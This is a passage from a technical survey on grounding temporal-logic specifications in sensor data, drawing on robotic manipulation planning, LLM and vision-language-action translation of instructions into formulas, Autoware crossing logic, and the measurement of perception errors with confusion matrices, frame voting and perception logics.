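The clauses can also conflict. If the person never takes their hand away, the arm cannot both keep still and deliver the cup. *Synthesis for LTL and LDL on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2015) studies synthesis when the controller cannot set some of the propositions, such as "hand". No controller exists for the cup task unless the engineer adds an assumption about the person. On a finite trace, the form used for patrolling robots, G F ¬hand, would only require the hand to be absent at the last step. A usable assumption needs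 a time bound, such as the person leaving the workspace clear for two minutes at some point in the first ten.

### The sensors behind the propositions

The formulas treat all five propositions alike, but each depends on different hardware.

| Proposition | Typical sensor | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| holding | finger position and motor current in the gripper | the fingers close on another object of similar width, or catch the handle without a firm grip |
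| empty | weight at the wrist, or a camera looking into the cup | the remaining liquid weighs less than the sensor's error, or the tilted cup faces away from the camera |
| in_sink | depth camera above the sink | the forearm blocks the view, or shiny steel gives no depth reading |
| hand | camera with a learned hand detector | the arm hides the hand, or the detector misses a hand in a glove |
| moving | joint encoders | rarely wrong |

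As with the red light, failing to detect a hand is dangerous, while a false alarm only causes a delay. For "empty", both errors cause trouble. A false positive sends a half-full cup to the sink, and a false negative makes the arm keep pouring from an empty cup.

Differences in sensor delay can also make a correct run appear to violate the specification. When the gripper opens, "holding" becomes false at once, but the camera may need three more frames to recognise the cup in the sink. During those frames both propositions are reported as false, so the trace violates the clause about dropping the cup.

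An engineer might set "holding" to true whenever the gripper receives the command to close, instead of measuring whether it holds the cup. The reported trace then records the robot's plan, so it stays the same even if the cup slips.

### From continuous poses to discrete states

A planner cannot search every possible pose of an arm and its objects. *Towards Manipulation Planning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (He, Lahijanian and colleagues, 2015) describes a simulated PR2, a two-armed mobile robot, serving customers at a counter. The positions of the robot and the objects together had 34 dimensions, so dividing each dimension into only ten intervals would give 10³⁴ cells.

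He and colleagues replace the poses with a short list of facts: the current action, the location of the gripper, the object in the gripper, if any, and the location of every object. The four actions are grasp, place, hold (carry an object) and move (travel with an empty gripper). Each location has room for one object, and an object in the gripper counts as being in an "intermediate area" between locations. The atomic propositions all have the form "object o is in a location labelled l".

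If there are L locations and n objects, the number of valid states is

2 × (L+1) × P(L+1, n)

where P(L+1, n) = (L+1) × L × … × (L−n+2) counts the ways to assign n objects to different places, with the gripper as one extra place. The factor L+1 is for the gripper's own location. The factor 2 is for the action, because an empty gripper can only move or grasp and a full one can only hold or place.

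With eight locations, one object gives 162 states, two give 1,296, four give 54,432 and six give 1,088,640. Each new object multiplies the total by the number of places still free, and properties of the objects multiply it further. If each of four cups could be full or empty, the 54,432 states would become 870,912.

The planner translates the formula into a finite automaton and combines it with these states, much as a model checker does. The combination is necessary because the automaton does not represent physical constraints. For the task of offering a snack box to three customers, the shortest path through the automaton puts the box in front of all three at once, which is impossible. The planner searches the combined graph for a sequence of actions, and a motion planner then tries to find a continuous path for each movement. If the motion planner runs out of time on a movement, the search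 penalizes that movement and may choose a different sequence.

In 50 runs on each of three tasks, the planner always succeeded within 100 seconds. For serving one drink, the automaton had 2 states, the search built 44,100 combined states, and planning took about 15 seconds on average. The hardest task, which involved two drinks, the snack box and a tip jar, needed 27 automaton states and 498,000 combined states, and took about 64 seconds. *Improvements in Synergistic Framework for Manipulation Tasks* (He and Kavraki) extended the method from four objects to as many as 15 by making the search first explore states from which fewer propositions still have to change.

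This planner could not handle the cup task as written. It accepts only co-safe formulas, whose satisfaction is settled after finitely many steps, whatever happens next. This rules out G, and therefore the clause about the hand. Its propositions cover only locations, so it cannot represent "empty" either. It also assumes that every grasp and placement succeeds, and it takes the objects' locations from the simulation. *Automated Abstraction of Manipulation Domains for Cost-Based Reactive Synthesis* (He, Lahijanian and colleagues, 2019) later addressed arms that work beside a person who may interfere.

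### Who writes the formula

An engineer can write the formula directly or use a tool. Tumova and colleagues mention a graphical interface for drawing missions and LTLMoP, which accepts goals in structured English. An engineer who writes the formula by hand can make the same errors as with traffic rules. In He and colleagues' hardest task, the robot should show the tip jar to customers who have already had snacks. For each customer, the formula contains F(snack ∧ F tip_jar), which requires the jar to come after the snacks but allows it to come before them as well. In the simulation, the jar stood in front of the first customer from the start.

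Software can also learn formulas from demonstrations of good behaviour, and sometimes of bad behaviour. The formulas it learns depend on what the demonstrations contain. Recordings in which nobody reaches into the workspace give no evidence for the clause about the hand. If the demonstrator always empties the cup before moving it to the sink, the demonstrations don't show whether the order is a requirement or a habit.

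The third option is to have a language model translate an instruction. In the *NeuroSTAR* tests, translators agreed far more often on short requirements than on long laws. The cup instruction has 19 words, which is much closer in length to the short requirements. But agreement does not prove that a translation is right, because all the translators can make the same mistake.

*ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for translating instructions into LTL formulas at a success rate the user chooses. The method builds each formula step by step by asking a language model a series of questions. At each step it measures the model's uncertainty with conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses examples with known answers to determine how far to rely on a model's confidence. If the model is not certain enough, the method turns to a second model and then,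 if necessary, to the user. The paper shows in theory and in experiments that the method achieves the chosen success rate on new instructions.

Conformal guarantees normally require the new instructions to resemble the examples. They also apply to a set of instructions as a whole, so at a success rate of 95%, one formula in 20 can still be wrong. Even a correct translation contains only what the instruction does, so the formula for "empty the cup and put it in the sink" will contain nothing about hands.

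### Temporal logic and vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that maps camera images and an instruction to robot motion. Several groups have combined such models, or alternatives to them, with temporal logic. In *STeP* (Torshizi, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model translates the instruction into a signal temporal logic (STL) formula, and a conventional motion controller carries it out. *Logic-VLA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a vision-language-action model an STL formula in addition to the instruction. *GraF-VTA* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) generates trajectories from a formula, camera images and the robot's state. *Beyond Natural-Language Instructions* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents TL-VLA, which replaces the instruction with a formula.

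| System | Test | Result | Source of the truth values |
|---|---|---|---|
| STeP | 49 simulated arm tasks with extra constraints | 80% completed without a violation | simulator state; on a real arm, a depth camera and image segmentation |
| Logic-VLA | simulated quadcopter flights in warehouses | 82.0% of flights satisfied formulas used in training | the drone's recorded position, scored after the flight |
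| GraF-VTA | 128 tasks for a simulated Panda arm | 62.5%, counting the best of 256 attempts | simulated trajectories, scored afterwards |
| TL-VLA | 128 tasks for a simulated Panda arm | 59.6%, counting the best of 256 attempts | simulated trajectories, scored afterwards |

A STeP formula consists of constraints that must always hold and an ordered list of goals. The software splits it into one formula per subtask and copies every constraint into each. A rule to keep away from a glass therefore still applies when the arm goes from opening a drawer to picking up a bowl. The controller plans 1.6 seconds ahead and favours motions with higher robustness. The vision-language model can only choose predicates from a fixed library, so somebody would have to add one for "empty" before STeP could do the cup task.

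To test the value of the formula, Torshizi and colleagues built a version in which the same kind of model writes a cost function for the controller instead of an STL formula. It completed 20% of the constrained tasks without a violation. When violations didn't count, it completed 27% and STeP completed 88%, so much of the gap comes from failing at the task itself. On a real UR3e arm, STeP beat this version in all four task categories, by up to 45 percentage points. On simulated tasks without constraints, STeP completed 82%, compared with 97% for π0.5, a leading vision-language-action model.

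Logic-VLA starts from π0.5, which Wang and colleagues trained first on flights that satisfied a given formula, then on pairs of flights in which one satisfied the formula and the other violated it. A version that never received the formulas satisfied 41.3% of them by chance, about half Logic-VLA's rate. On familiar types of formula with new thresholds and times, Logic-VLA satisfied 74.8%. These rates are far too low for a rule that protects a person's hand. Success at the original navigation task fell only slightly, from 90.5% to 89.0%.

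Liu, Sun and colleagues tested Logic-VLA on a simulated arm as well as a quadcopter, using CALVIN, a benchmark in which the arm has to complete five tasks in a row. Logic-VLA, adapted for the benchmark, finished all five in 54.2% of sequences, compared with 62.3% for TL-VLA and 48.6% for a similar model that received ordinary instructions. Replacing that model's instructions with formulas, without further training, lowered its rate to 30.8%. Performance improved only after the group also trained the model on robot data with formulas.

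The Panda results look better than they would on a working robot. A task counts as solved if any of 256 generated trajectories satisfies the formula, and the evaluation checks this with simulator data. A robot in a kitchen has to choose one trajectory without that data. With only one attempt, TL-VLA solved 18.75% of the tasks. Even with 256 attempts, GraF-VTA solved only 42% of the tasks that combined several goals, though it solved every task with a single goal.

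None of the three learned policies has to output a truth value for each proposition while the robot is moving, so an engineer has no reported sequence of truth values to compare with the true one. TL-VLA, for example, receives a fixed formula and has to infer from the images which goals it has already reached. Liu, Zheng and colleagues tested indirectly whether GraF-VTA connects the objects in a formula to the right parts of the image. They swapped two objects in the formula and measured whether the network's attention moved to the newly named object. The attention clearly moved in one simple navigation environment, but the average shift on the Panda arm was close to zero.

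STeP does compute its predicates during the run, and its record of them helps it recover from failures. In one test, a ketchup bottle inside a drawer kept it from closing. The record showed that the drawer had stopped at a fixed position, still open. With the record, the vision-language model found a plan that worked in 11 of 20 trials, compared with 4 of 20 without it.

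## Turning sensor data into true or false propositions

Evaluating an LTL formula requires one truth value per proposition at every time step. To decide whether a pedestrian is at a crossing, a driverless car processes camera images and lidar returns (distances measured with laser pulses) in several stages. At each stage, an engineer has to set a number or a rule that affects how often the final truth value is wrong.

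### From raw data to a truth value

Suppose a man stands at the kerb next to a marked crossing, partly hidden by a parked van, while a car approaches at 15 m/s (54 km/h). The engineer has chosen the car's sensors, their positions and their rate of ten recordings a second. If the van hides the man completely, no later processing stage can detect him. The *Crosswalk* module of Autoware, an open-source driving system, can be set to slow the car when a large enough area near the crossing is out of view, even if it has detected nobody.

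A neural network then marks the parts of the data that may contain an object and gives each a score between 0 and 1. The engineer sets the minimum score for a detection to count. If the threshold is 0.5 and a man scores 0.45 in one frame and 0.6 in the next, the system detects him only in the second. With a threshold of 0.4, it would detect him in both, but it would also mistake more poles and shadows for people.

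The network also assigns a class to each object, and the engineer decides which classes matter at a crossing. Autoware has separate switches for pedestrians, bicycles, motorcycles and unknown objects. If the engineer switches "unknown" off, the car ignores a person whom the network cannot classify, such as someone carrying a mattress, but leaving it on means the car may stop for a plastic bag blowing across the road.

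A tracker links detections across frames that probably come from the same object and estimates the object's velocity. Autoware's *multi_object_tracker* accepts a link only if the distance and the object's size are within limits that depend on the class. It runs a pedestrian model and a bicycle model side by side, so that a track can change from one class to the other. By default it keeps a track for one second after the detections stop, and the car covers 15 metres in that time. This preserves the man's track if the van briefly hides him, but it also delays the removal of false detections and of pedestrians who have left. In an earlier version, a pedestrian track needed three measurements before it counted as confident, and by default the software did not pass on less certain tracks, so pedestrians appeared late.

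Some propositions also need tracking because they refer to a particular object over time. Anderson, Hoxha and colleagues (2026), in *Spatio-Temporal Grounding of Large Language Models from Perception Streams*, distinguish between finding a car in each of two frames and finding the same car in both. "A pedestrian is at the crossing" can be true whoever the pedestrian is, but "The pedestrian for whom the car stopped has left" is about one person. If the tracker swaps two people as they pass each other, the second proposition can be assigned the wrong truth value even though the detector found both people.

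Next, the software has to determine where the man is relative to the crossing. The engineer can take the crossing's position from a map or detect its markings with a live camera. Autoware's *Crosswalk attribute* guide has users draw each crossing by hand on a map made from lidar points, and its *category crosswalk* guidelines require a polygon that covers the crossing. The car also needs its own position to use the map. If its estimate is half a metre off, a man standing 0.3 metres outside the polygon can appear to be inside it. Map errors also recur on every drive past the same spot. A camera could detect that a crossing had moved since the map was drawn, but it could not detect markings covered by snow.

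The last choice is how to define "at the crossing". The man is on the kerb, outside the polygon. Autoware draws a wider attention area around the crossing and checks anyone whose predicted path meets that area. It then compares how long the car and the pedestrian would each take to reach the point of conflict. In the documentation's example settings, the car does not have to stop if it would arrive more than 4 seconds before the pedestrian or more than 13 seconds after. The proposition now depends on a forecast of the man's movement, so an error in his estimated speed can change its truth value.

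An error in one proposition can also change the value of another. When a pedestrian light is red, Autoware does not predict the movements of pedestrians near the light, and the crossing module does not yield to them. If the software misclassifies a green pedestrian light as red, the car may fail to yield to a pedestrian it has clearly detected.

### Labels for planned movements

A planner needs truth values for movements that the car has not made yet. Paden, Liu and Cullen (2018), in *Accelerated Labeling of Discrete Abstractions for Planning Under LTL Specifications*, assign propositions to short planned movements. A movement e gets the label "pedestrian" exactly when

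(⋃ₜ F(x(t))) ∩ S ≠ ∅

where F(x(t)) is the area the car would occupy at time t and S is the area associated with the pedestrian. In words, the area that the car sweeps over during the movement touches the pedestrian's area. The engineer chooses the size of S and the grid on which the software compares the two areas.

The label therefore means "true at some point during the movement". This is cautious for "pedestrian", because even a brief overlap rules the movement out. It is too lenient for "in_lane", because a movement that starts in the lane and then leaves it still gets the label and so does not violate G in_lane. The engineer can avoid this by defining "outside_lane" and forbidding that instead.

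### The world, the report and the robot's knowledge

The red-light example used "red" for the light and "seen_red" for the report of it. Sakçak, Shell and O'Kane (2025), in *Limits of specifiability for sensor-based robotic planning tasks*, show that this choice determines which tasks an engineer can specify at all. They define a task T as a set of complete runs, each of which records the robot's states, actions and observations. A function c removes some of this information, such as all the states. The task can be expressed in terms of what remains only if

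c⁻¹(c(T)) = T

This means that no successful run looks the same as an unsuccessful one once c has removed the information.

Two runs can have identical camera data and identical actions even though a man is crossing, hidden behind a van, in one and the road is empty in the other. The requirement "Never enter the crossing while a pedestrian is on it" can fail in the first run and hold in the second. No formula about observations and actions alone can distinguish the two runs, so the requirement has to refer to the state of the world.

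Other tasks cannot be specified with propositions about the world alone. Sakçak and colleagues describe a robot that starts on one of two sides of a symmetrical building and has to find out which side it is on. Its light sensor gives either a definite or an indeterminate reading. The robot can pass through the same cells in two runs and get a definite reading in only one, so a formula about positions cannot express the task. The specification needs a proposition about the robot's observations or what it knows.

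### Measured quantities

"The speed is at most 0.1 m/s" has an exact meaning, and an engineer can check it with a better instrument. The sensor's error is also measured in metres per second, so the engineer can allow for it with a margin. If a car must keep at least 2 metres from an obstacle and its distance sensor is off by at most 0.3 metres, requiring a reading of at least 2.3 metres guarantees that the car is far enough away.

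Specifications often leave this margin out. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) cites a specification for an unmanned aircraft with the proposition "horizontal intruder distance > 250". The specification uses the perception system's output as if the measured distance were exact.

### Object classes

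"Pedestrian" has no threshold that an instrument could check. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), which adapts the car industry's safety standard ISO 26262 to machine learning, tries to define the class by logical conditions. A sufficient condition is that the object is standing and has two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected. A person in a wheelchair does not meet this condition, and neither does someone whose head is behind a signpost. A necessary condition is that the object is less than 8 feet (2.4 metres) tall, which is also true of a litter bin. The definition does not classify the many objects that meet the necessary condition but fail the sufficient one.

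A program also can't test the sufficient condition on an image without definitions of "leg", "arm", "torso" and "head" in terms of pixels, and nobody has those either. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* calls this a grounding problem.

*CAMUS* (2019), a framework for specifying perception systems with simulators, makes a related argument. To state formally that a detector found every pedestrian in an image, an engineer has to know where the pedestrians are, if there are any. A program that could extract this from the image without mistakes would already have solved the detection problem. A simulator has this information because it placed the pedestrians, but "pedestrian" then means whatever the simulator draws as one.

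Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, conclude that a formal specification of a task that mimics human perception is very hard to write, if not impossible. They recommend specifying the whole vehicle instead. For an automatic braking system, they require

G(moving → dist(car, object) > Δ)

where Δ is a minimum safe distance. This formula doesn't need a definition of "pedestrian", which is a real advantage for collision avoidance. The car still has to detect the object and measure the distance, however. Some traffic rules also depend on the class, since a driver has to give way to a person at a crossing but not to a litter bin. Seshia and colleagues can derive constraints on the network's inputs from the requirement on the vehicle, but they describe these as a guide to where to look for failures, and do not regard them as a specification of the network.

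Engineers can specify some properties of a detector without defining the class it detects, such as pedestrians. For example, shifting an image by one pixel must not change the detector's answer. Tests of these properties can expose faults, but a detector that never reports a pedestrian passes all of them.

Another approach defines a proposition by examples. In *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that building a separate classifier for each proposition, such as "the gripper is holding the object", adds errors and work whenever the vocabulary grows. They use a pretrained vision network to turn each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar scenes have embeddings close together. The engineer supplies reference images, and the proposition is true if the current embedding is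 within a distance ε of the nearest reference embedding.

In one example from Kapoor and colleagues, the reference images show an object that the gripper has not grasped. The distances in four successive frames are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, and ε is 0.409. The proposition "not grasped" is true in the first three frames and false in the fourth, when the gripper has grasped the object. With ε at 0.400, it would have turned false one frame earlier. They therefore calibrate ε on data. The reference images and ε together define the proposition, so a reviewer has to inspect both.

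Bensalem and colleagues propose adding the uncertainty to the proposition itself. They write "pedestrian" with two subscripts, ε and δ, where ε bounds the probability of error and δ sets the confidence in that bound. The bound can apply to the current image or to all the images the detector might receive next. They recommend a bound for the current image if perception failures may coincide with failures in other components. Fog, for example, can blind the camera and also slow the car's reaction to everything else. The subscripts show readers of the formula that the proposition is uncertain, but someone still has to estimate the error by comparing the detector's output with human judgements.

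### Judgements about intent and authority

"The man at the kerb wants to cross" is harder still to evaluate, because even a perfect image may not settle it. Autoware treats the proposition as false if the person stands still near the crossing for long enough, with a time limit that depends on their distance from the crossing. Once the car has also waited for a set time, it drives on. This rule can fail to distinguish a man reading his phone from a woman waiting for the car to stop completely.

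An engineer can test such a judgement only afterwards, for example by counting a person as intending to cross if they step onto the road within five seconds. The car's own behaviour affects the result. If it doesn't slow down, someone who wanted to cross may stay on the kerb and be counted as not intending to cross.

A camera can recognise a uniform and a raised arm, but a person's authority to direct traffic depends on legal facts that no sensor records. To be cautious, an engineer can have the car obey anyone who signals it to stop, but require confirmation from a remote operator before it follows a signal to drive through a red light.

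### What one wrong frame does under each operator

The effect of a single error depends on where the proposition appears in the formula. In these examples, the reported value is wrong in one frame and correct in all others.

| Formula | Wrong report in one frame | Effect on the reported trace |
|---|---|---|
| G in_lane | the car is not in its lane | the formula is violated, and no later frame can repair it |
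| F in_sink | the cup is in the sink | the task counts as finished while the gripper still holds the cup |
| wait U clear | the crossing is clear | the duty to wait ends with a pedestrian still on the road |
| wait U clear | the car is not waiting | the formula is violated although the car stood still |
| G(request → F response) | somebody made a request | the robot owes a response to nobody |
| G F charger, infinite trace | the robot is at the charger, or is not | none |

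The false "clear" is the most dangerous of these, because the controller acts on it and can drive the car towards a person. A false violation of G in_lane in a log takes up some of an engineer's time.

The opposite errors often do less damage. If the software misses the cup in the sink for one frame, F in_sink becomes true one frame later. A single wrong "in lane" report hides a departure from the lane only if the departure lasts one frame.

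On an infinite trace, a finite number of wrong frames cannot change the truth value of G F p or F G p. On a finite trace, both formulas depend only on whether p holds at the last step, so a single wrong frame there can change the result. For example, a cleaning robot that completes its shift correctly and returns to the charger can still fail G F charger if the last frame in its log is wrong.

The controller's rules can make an error permanent. Autoware's *Driving through a crosswalk* says that at a crossing without lights, the car stops for a pedestrian, waits a few seconds and checks whether anyone is on its planned path. If the path is free, the car drives on and does not stop again for that crossing. The same can happen if the detector loses the pedestrian at this check. Because the tracker keeps a lost pedestrian for a second, one missed frame would not be enough to cause this, but a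 longer gap could be.

False detections cause the reverse problem. According to Autoware, perception may mistake a tree or pole for a pedestrian, or lose track of a real pedestrian and report the same person as new. The car may then stop suddenly at the crossing. Users can enable an option that makes the car ignore newly detected stationary objects at crossings with traffic lights. This prevents sudden stops for trees, but the car also ignores a stationary person who is detected late.

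### A three-second stop with a noisy speed sensor

The stop-sign rule requires a car to stand still, with a speed of at most 0.1 m/s, for three seconds. At ten samples a second, this means 31 consecutive samples, counting both ends. Suppose the car is stationary, its speed sensor has Gaussian noise that is independent between samples and has a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s, and the software accepts readings between −0.1 and 0.1 m/s.

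The limit is two standard deviations from zero, so each reading passes with a probability of 0.954. All 31 pass with a probability of

0.9545³¹ ≈ 0.24

A car that stops correctly for exactly three seconds therefore passes the test only about 25% of the time. If the software accepts every negative reading and checks only the upper limit, the car passes 49% of the time, which is still far too low.

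The noise also affects a controller that waits for its own readings to confirm the stop. Autoware's *Stop Line* module, for example, lets the car set off only after it has been stopped for a required time. If the timer restarted after every reading outside the two-sided limit, a stationary car would need about 71 samples on average to get 31 in a row within the limit, so it would wait about seven seconds at a three-second stop.

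Raising the tolerance to 0.2 m/s, or four standard deviations, lets the stationary car pass about 99.8% of the time. But a car that creeps forward at 0.12 m/s, which is too fast under the original limit, also passes about 17% of the time, and it rolls 36 centimetres while the software counts it as stopped. With a perfect sensor, the new tolerance would accept a car that rolls 60 centimetres.

Averaging works better here. The mean of the last five readings has a standard deviation of 0.05/√5, or about 0.022 m/s. With the original tolerance of 0.1 m/s, a stationary car passes more than 99.9% of the time, and the car creeping at 0.12 m/s passes less than once in 100,000 attempts. The average reacts more slowly, because for up to 0.4 seconds after the car stops it still includes readings from when the car was moving.

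### Voting over several frames

A detector's output is already true or false, so the software counts detections instead of averaging them. Suppose a pedestrian takes five seconds to cross in front of a waiting car, and the detector misses them in 1% of frames. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one miss in the 50 frames is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

With a 99% detection rate, a controller that follows "wait until the crossing is clear" and acts on each frame alone would release the car too early at about two crossings in five. The detections therefore need further processing before the controller can use them for this purpose.

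Now let the proposition be true only if the detector found a pedestrian in at least three of the last five frames. Once the pedestrian has been in view for five frames, the vote fails only if the detector misses at least three of them. The probability of this is

10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00001

or about 1 in 100,000. Over the 50 frames, the risk of releasing the car too early falls from 39% to at most 0.05%.

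The vote also delays the response to a new pedestrian. The third detection comes two frames, or 0.2 seconds, after the first. A car at 15 m/s travels 3 metres in that time, in addition to the 28 metres it needs to stop when braking at 4 m/s². The engineer has to include this delay when checking whether the car can stop in time.

Other voting rules change the balance between misses and false alarms. The results below are for a detector that also reports a pedestrian in 1% of empty frames.

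| Detections needed | Chance of missing a pedestrian | Chance of a false alarm | Delay when one appears | Delay when one leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the current frame only | 1% | 1% | none | none |
| 1 of the last 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 4.9% | none | 0.4 s |
| 3 of the last 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 s | 0.2 s |
| 5 of the last 5 | 4.9% | 1 in 10 billion | 0.4 s | none |

The miss and false-alarm rates are per frame and apply once either all the frames in the window contain a pedestrian or none do. The very small rates depend entirely on assuming that errors in different frames are independent. Successive frames show almost the same scene, so a detector that misses a man behind a van in one frame will probably miss him in the next, and the vote does not correct errors that persist like this.

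The best rule depends on how the specification uses the proposition. A car waiting at a crossing can reasonably use a rule of one detection in five frames, because a false alarm causes only a short delay, while a miss could injure someone. The same rule would work poorly for "the cup is in the sink" if a single false detection would end the task. The engineer can require detections in all five frames for that proposition, since the cup will still be in the sink half a second later.

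## Measuring perception errors and computing their effect on the specification

The voting calculations assumed a detector that misses a pedestrian in 1% of frames. An engineer has to measure a real detector's miss rate on recordings in which people have labeled the objects present. The engineer can then compute how often the errors make the car violate its specification.

### The confusion matrix, precision and recall

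*Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, a thesis chapter from the California Institute of Technology, gives a confusion matrix for PointPillars, a neural network that detects objects in lidar data. The matrix compares the classes PointPillars reports with the true classes, using recordings from nuScenes, a public collection of city drives. The "obstacle" class covers vehicles and other objects.

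| Report | Truth: pedestrian | Truth: obstacle | Truth: nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| pedestrian | 14,884 | 751 | 2,488 |
| obstacle | 650 | 48,693 | 1,760 |
| nothing | 7,966 | 14,921 | 29,748 |

Recall is the share of a class that the system reports correctly. The first column contains 23,500 pedestrians, so recall for pedestrians is 14,884/23,500, or 63%. Precision is the share of reports of a class that are correct. The first row contains 18,123 reports of a pedestrian, so precision for pedestrians is 14,884/18,123, or 82%. Some papers swap the rows and columns, in which case recall is calculated from the row total and precision from the column total.

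Precision depends on how common the class is in the recordings. A detector that finds 90% of pedestrians and reports one in 1% of empty scenes has a precision of 99% if half the scenes contain a pedestrian, but only 48% if one scene in 100 does. Predicting the car's behaviour therefore requires the rates within each column, which are the probabilities of each report given the true class.

### Counting propositions instead of objects

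Suppose three people are waiting at a crossing and the detector finds two of them. A confusion matrix over object classes records one miss in three. But the controller only uses the proposition "a pedestrian is at the crossing", and the detector got that right.

Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2022), in *Evaluation Metrics for Object Detection for Autonomous Systems*, therefore label the rows and columns with sets of propositions, such as {pedestrian, obstacle}. Each image adds one to the cell in the column for the propositions that were true and the row for those the detector reported. They also build a separate matrix for each range of distances, because detectors perform better on objects closer to the car.

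In a test on 85 nuScenes scenes, the camera-based detector YOLOv3 found 31 of the 158 pedestrians within 10 metres of the car, or 20%. Counted by proposition, it reported a pedestrian in 27 of the 107 images where one was present, or 25%. For obstacles, the rates were 21% by object and 34% by proposition.

They used these matrices to compute the probability that a car obeys its rules at a crossing, with a method explained below. The results were only around 20%. Splitting the class matrix by distance roughly doubled the probability at low speeds, and the proposition matrices gave higher values than the class matrices. The group attributes the low results to the lack of tracking and to a detector that used only camera images and had been trained on a different dataset.

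A higher probability is not evidence of a better prediction, and Badithela and colleagues did not compare any of the results with the behaviour of a real car. The argument for the proposition matrix is that it counts the errors the controller reacts to. Their matrices also leave out detections that match no marked object, so the detector appears never to report a pedestrian on an empty road, which hides one cause of unnecessary stops.

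The proposition matrix can also overstate how well a detector performs. Lidar scans all around a car, so the detector can correctly report "a pedestrian is within 10 metres" because it detected someone behind the car, even if it missed the person in front. *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements* divides each distance band into patches about 2.5 metres wide, roughly the width of a car, and evaluates the propositions in each patch. Where pedestrians were the only objects within 10 metres, PointPillars got the propositions exactly right for 72% of whole bands but 65% of patches. With patches, the probability of obeying the rules was between those obtained with the class matrix and the undivided proposition matrix. The areas used for evaluation should match those the controller uses.

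The counts in the chapter also show how much distance matters for this detector:

| Distance | Pedestrians reported correctly | Obstacles reported correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 m | 64% | 90% |
| 11 to 20 m | 66% | 86% |
| 21 to 30 m | 62% | 77% |
| 31 to 40 m | 60% | 69% |

A single matrix would describe the detector's performance on pedestrians fairly well. For obstacles, it would understate performance close to the car and overstate it far away.

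### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose a detector makes no errors in n independent trials. If its true error rate were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. With 95% confidence, the true error rate is therefore at most about 3/n. After 300 trials without an error, the detector may still fail once in 100 trials. To show that it fails less than once in a million, an engineer needs three million trials without an error.

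Consecutive video frames are not independent trials. Five minutes of video at ten frames a second contains 3,000 frames, but they may show only a dozen pedestrians in one kind of weather. An engineer who sets n to 3,000 would claim an error rate below 0.1% based on only a dozen encounters.

*Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (2026) recommends reporting error rates with their denominators, calculating uncertainty over blocks of time, counting whole dangerous events that the system missed, and running the decision rule on the true positions. An earlier laboratory study of a robot that stops for people had reported false alarms in 65% of frames and no missed dangers. The 2026 paper shows that this pattern follows from the stopping rule, which considered only a person's sideways position and ignored distance, so it would produce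 many false alarms even with perfect perception.

### Requirements on the perception output

A confusion matrix treats every frame separately, so it cannot show that an object changed class from one frame to the next. Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL), which Dokhanchi and colleagues introduced in 2018, can express requirements across frames. Its formulas refer to individual objects and to the class and confidence the perception system assigns to them. They can also store the time an object appeared and compare its properties then with its properties later.

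Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, give this example: a new object must receive a class within one second and then keep it until it disappears. The second part has the form

G ∀a (a has a class → G ∀b (b is the same object as a → class(b) = class(a)))

where class(a) is the class at the earlier frame. In a short sequence from KITTI, a public driving dataset, a detector labelled one road user as a cyclist in the first two frames and as a pedestrian in the third, which violates the requirement. If this is too strict, an engineer can require the correct class in four of every five frames.

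Hekmatnejad and colleagues extend TQTL to Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL), which can also describe how regions of an image overlap. One STPL formula requires that if an object detected with high confidence disappears somewhere other than the edge of the image, another object must have been blocking it. Other formulas can require that objects do not jump across the image between frames, or that every three-dimensional box around an object contains at least one lidar point.

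The group applied the formula about vanishing objects to KITTI's labels and found inconsistent uses of "largely occluded" in 17 of the 21 sequences. In one sequence of 390 images, the software flagged three frames in less than two seconds. In each, a label changed from "partly occluded" to "largely occluded" in a way that did not fit the rest. Engineers treat labels like these as ground truth when they build confusion matrices, so errors in the labels also distort the measured error rates.

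Many of these checks do not need the true labels, so engineers can run them on any recording. But they test only consistency, so a detector that labels every cyclist a pedestrian in every frame still satisfies the rule that an object must keep its class.

### From a matrix to the probability of obeying the rules

*Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) shows how to combine a confusion matrix with a controller and an LTL formula. In its example, a car drives along a road of 65 cells towards a crossing next to cell 57. The crossing contains a pedestrian, another object or nothing, and this never changes. The car's speed is the number of cells it covers per step and can change by at most one per step.

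Let "ped" mean that a pedestrian is at the crossing, "before" that the car is in cells 1 to 55, "at" that it is in cell 56, and "stopped" that its speed is zero. The three formulas are

- φ₁ = G(¬ped → ¬(at ∧ stopped))
- φ₂ = G(ped → (before ∨ (at ∧ stopped)))
- φ₃ = G ¬(before ∧ stopped)

The car must not stop at the crossing when no pedestrian is there, must stop in cell 56 when a pedestrian is there, and must not stop before cell 56. As printed in the paper, the third formula also forbids stopping in cell 56, which would contradict the second. The paper's description gives the correct range. The thesis chapter corrects the third formula but weakens the second by applying it only while the car is in cell 56. A car moving five cells per step can then satisfy the second formula without stopping, by jumping from cell 54 to cell 59.

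The confusion matrix in the example contains these probabilities:

| Report | Truth: pedestrian | Truth: object | Truth: nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| pedestrian | 10/15 | 2/15 | 3/15 |
| object | 2/15 | 11/15 | 2/15 |
| nothing | 3/15 | 2/15 | 10/15 |

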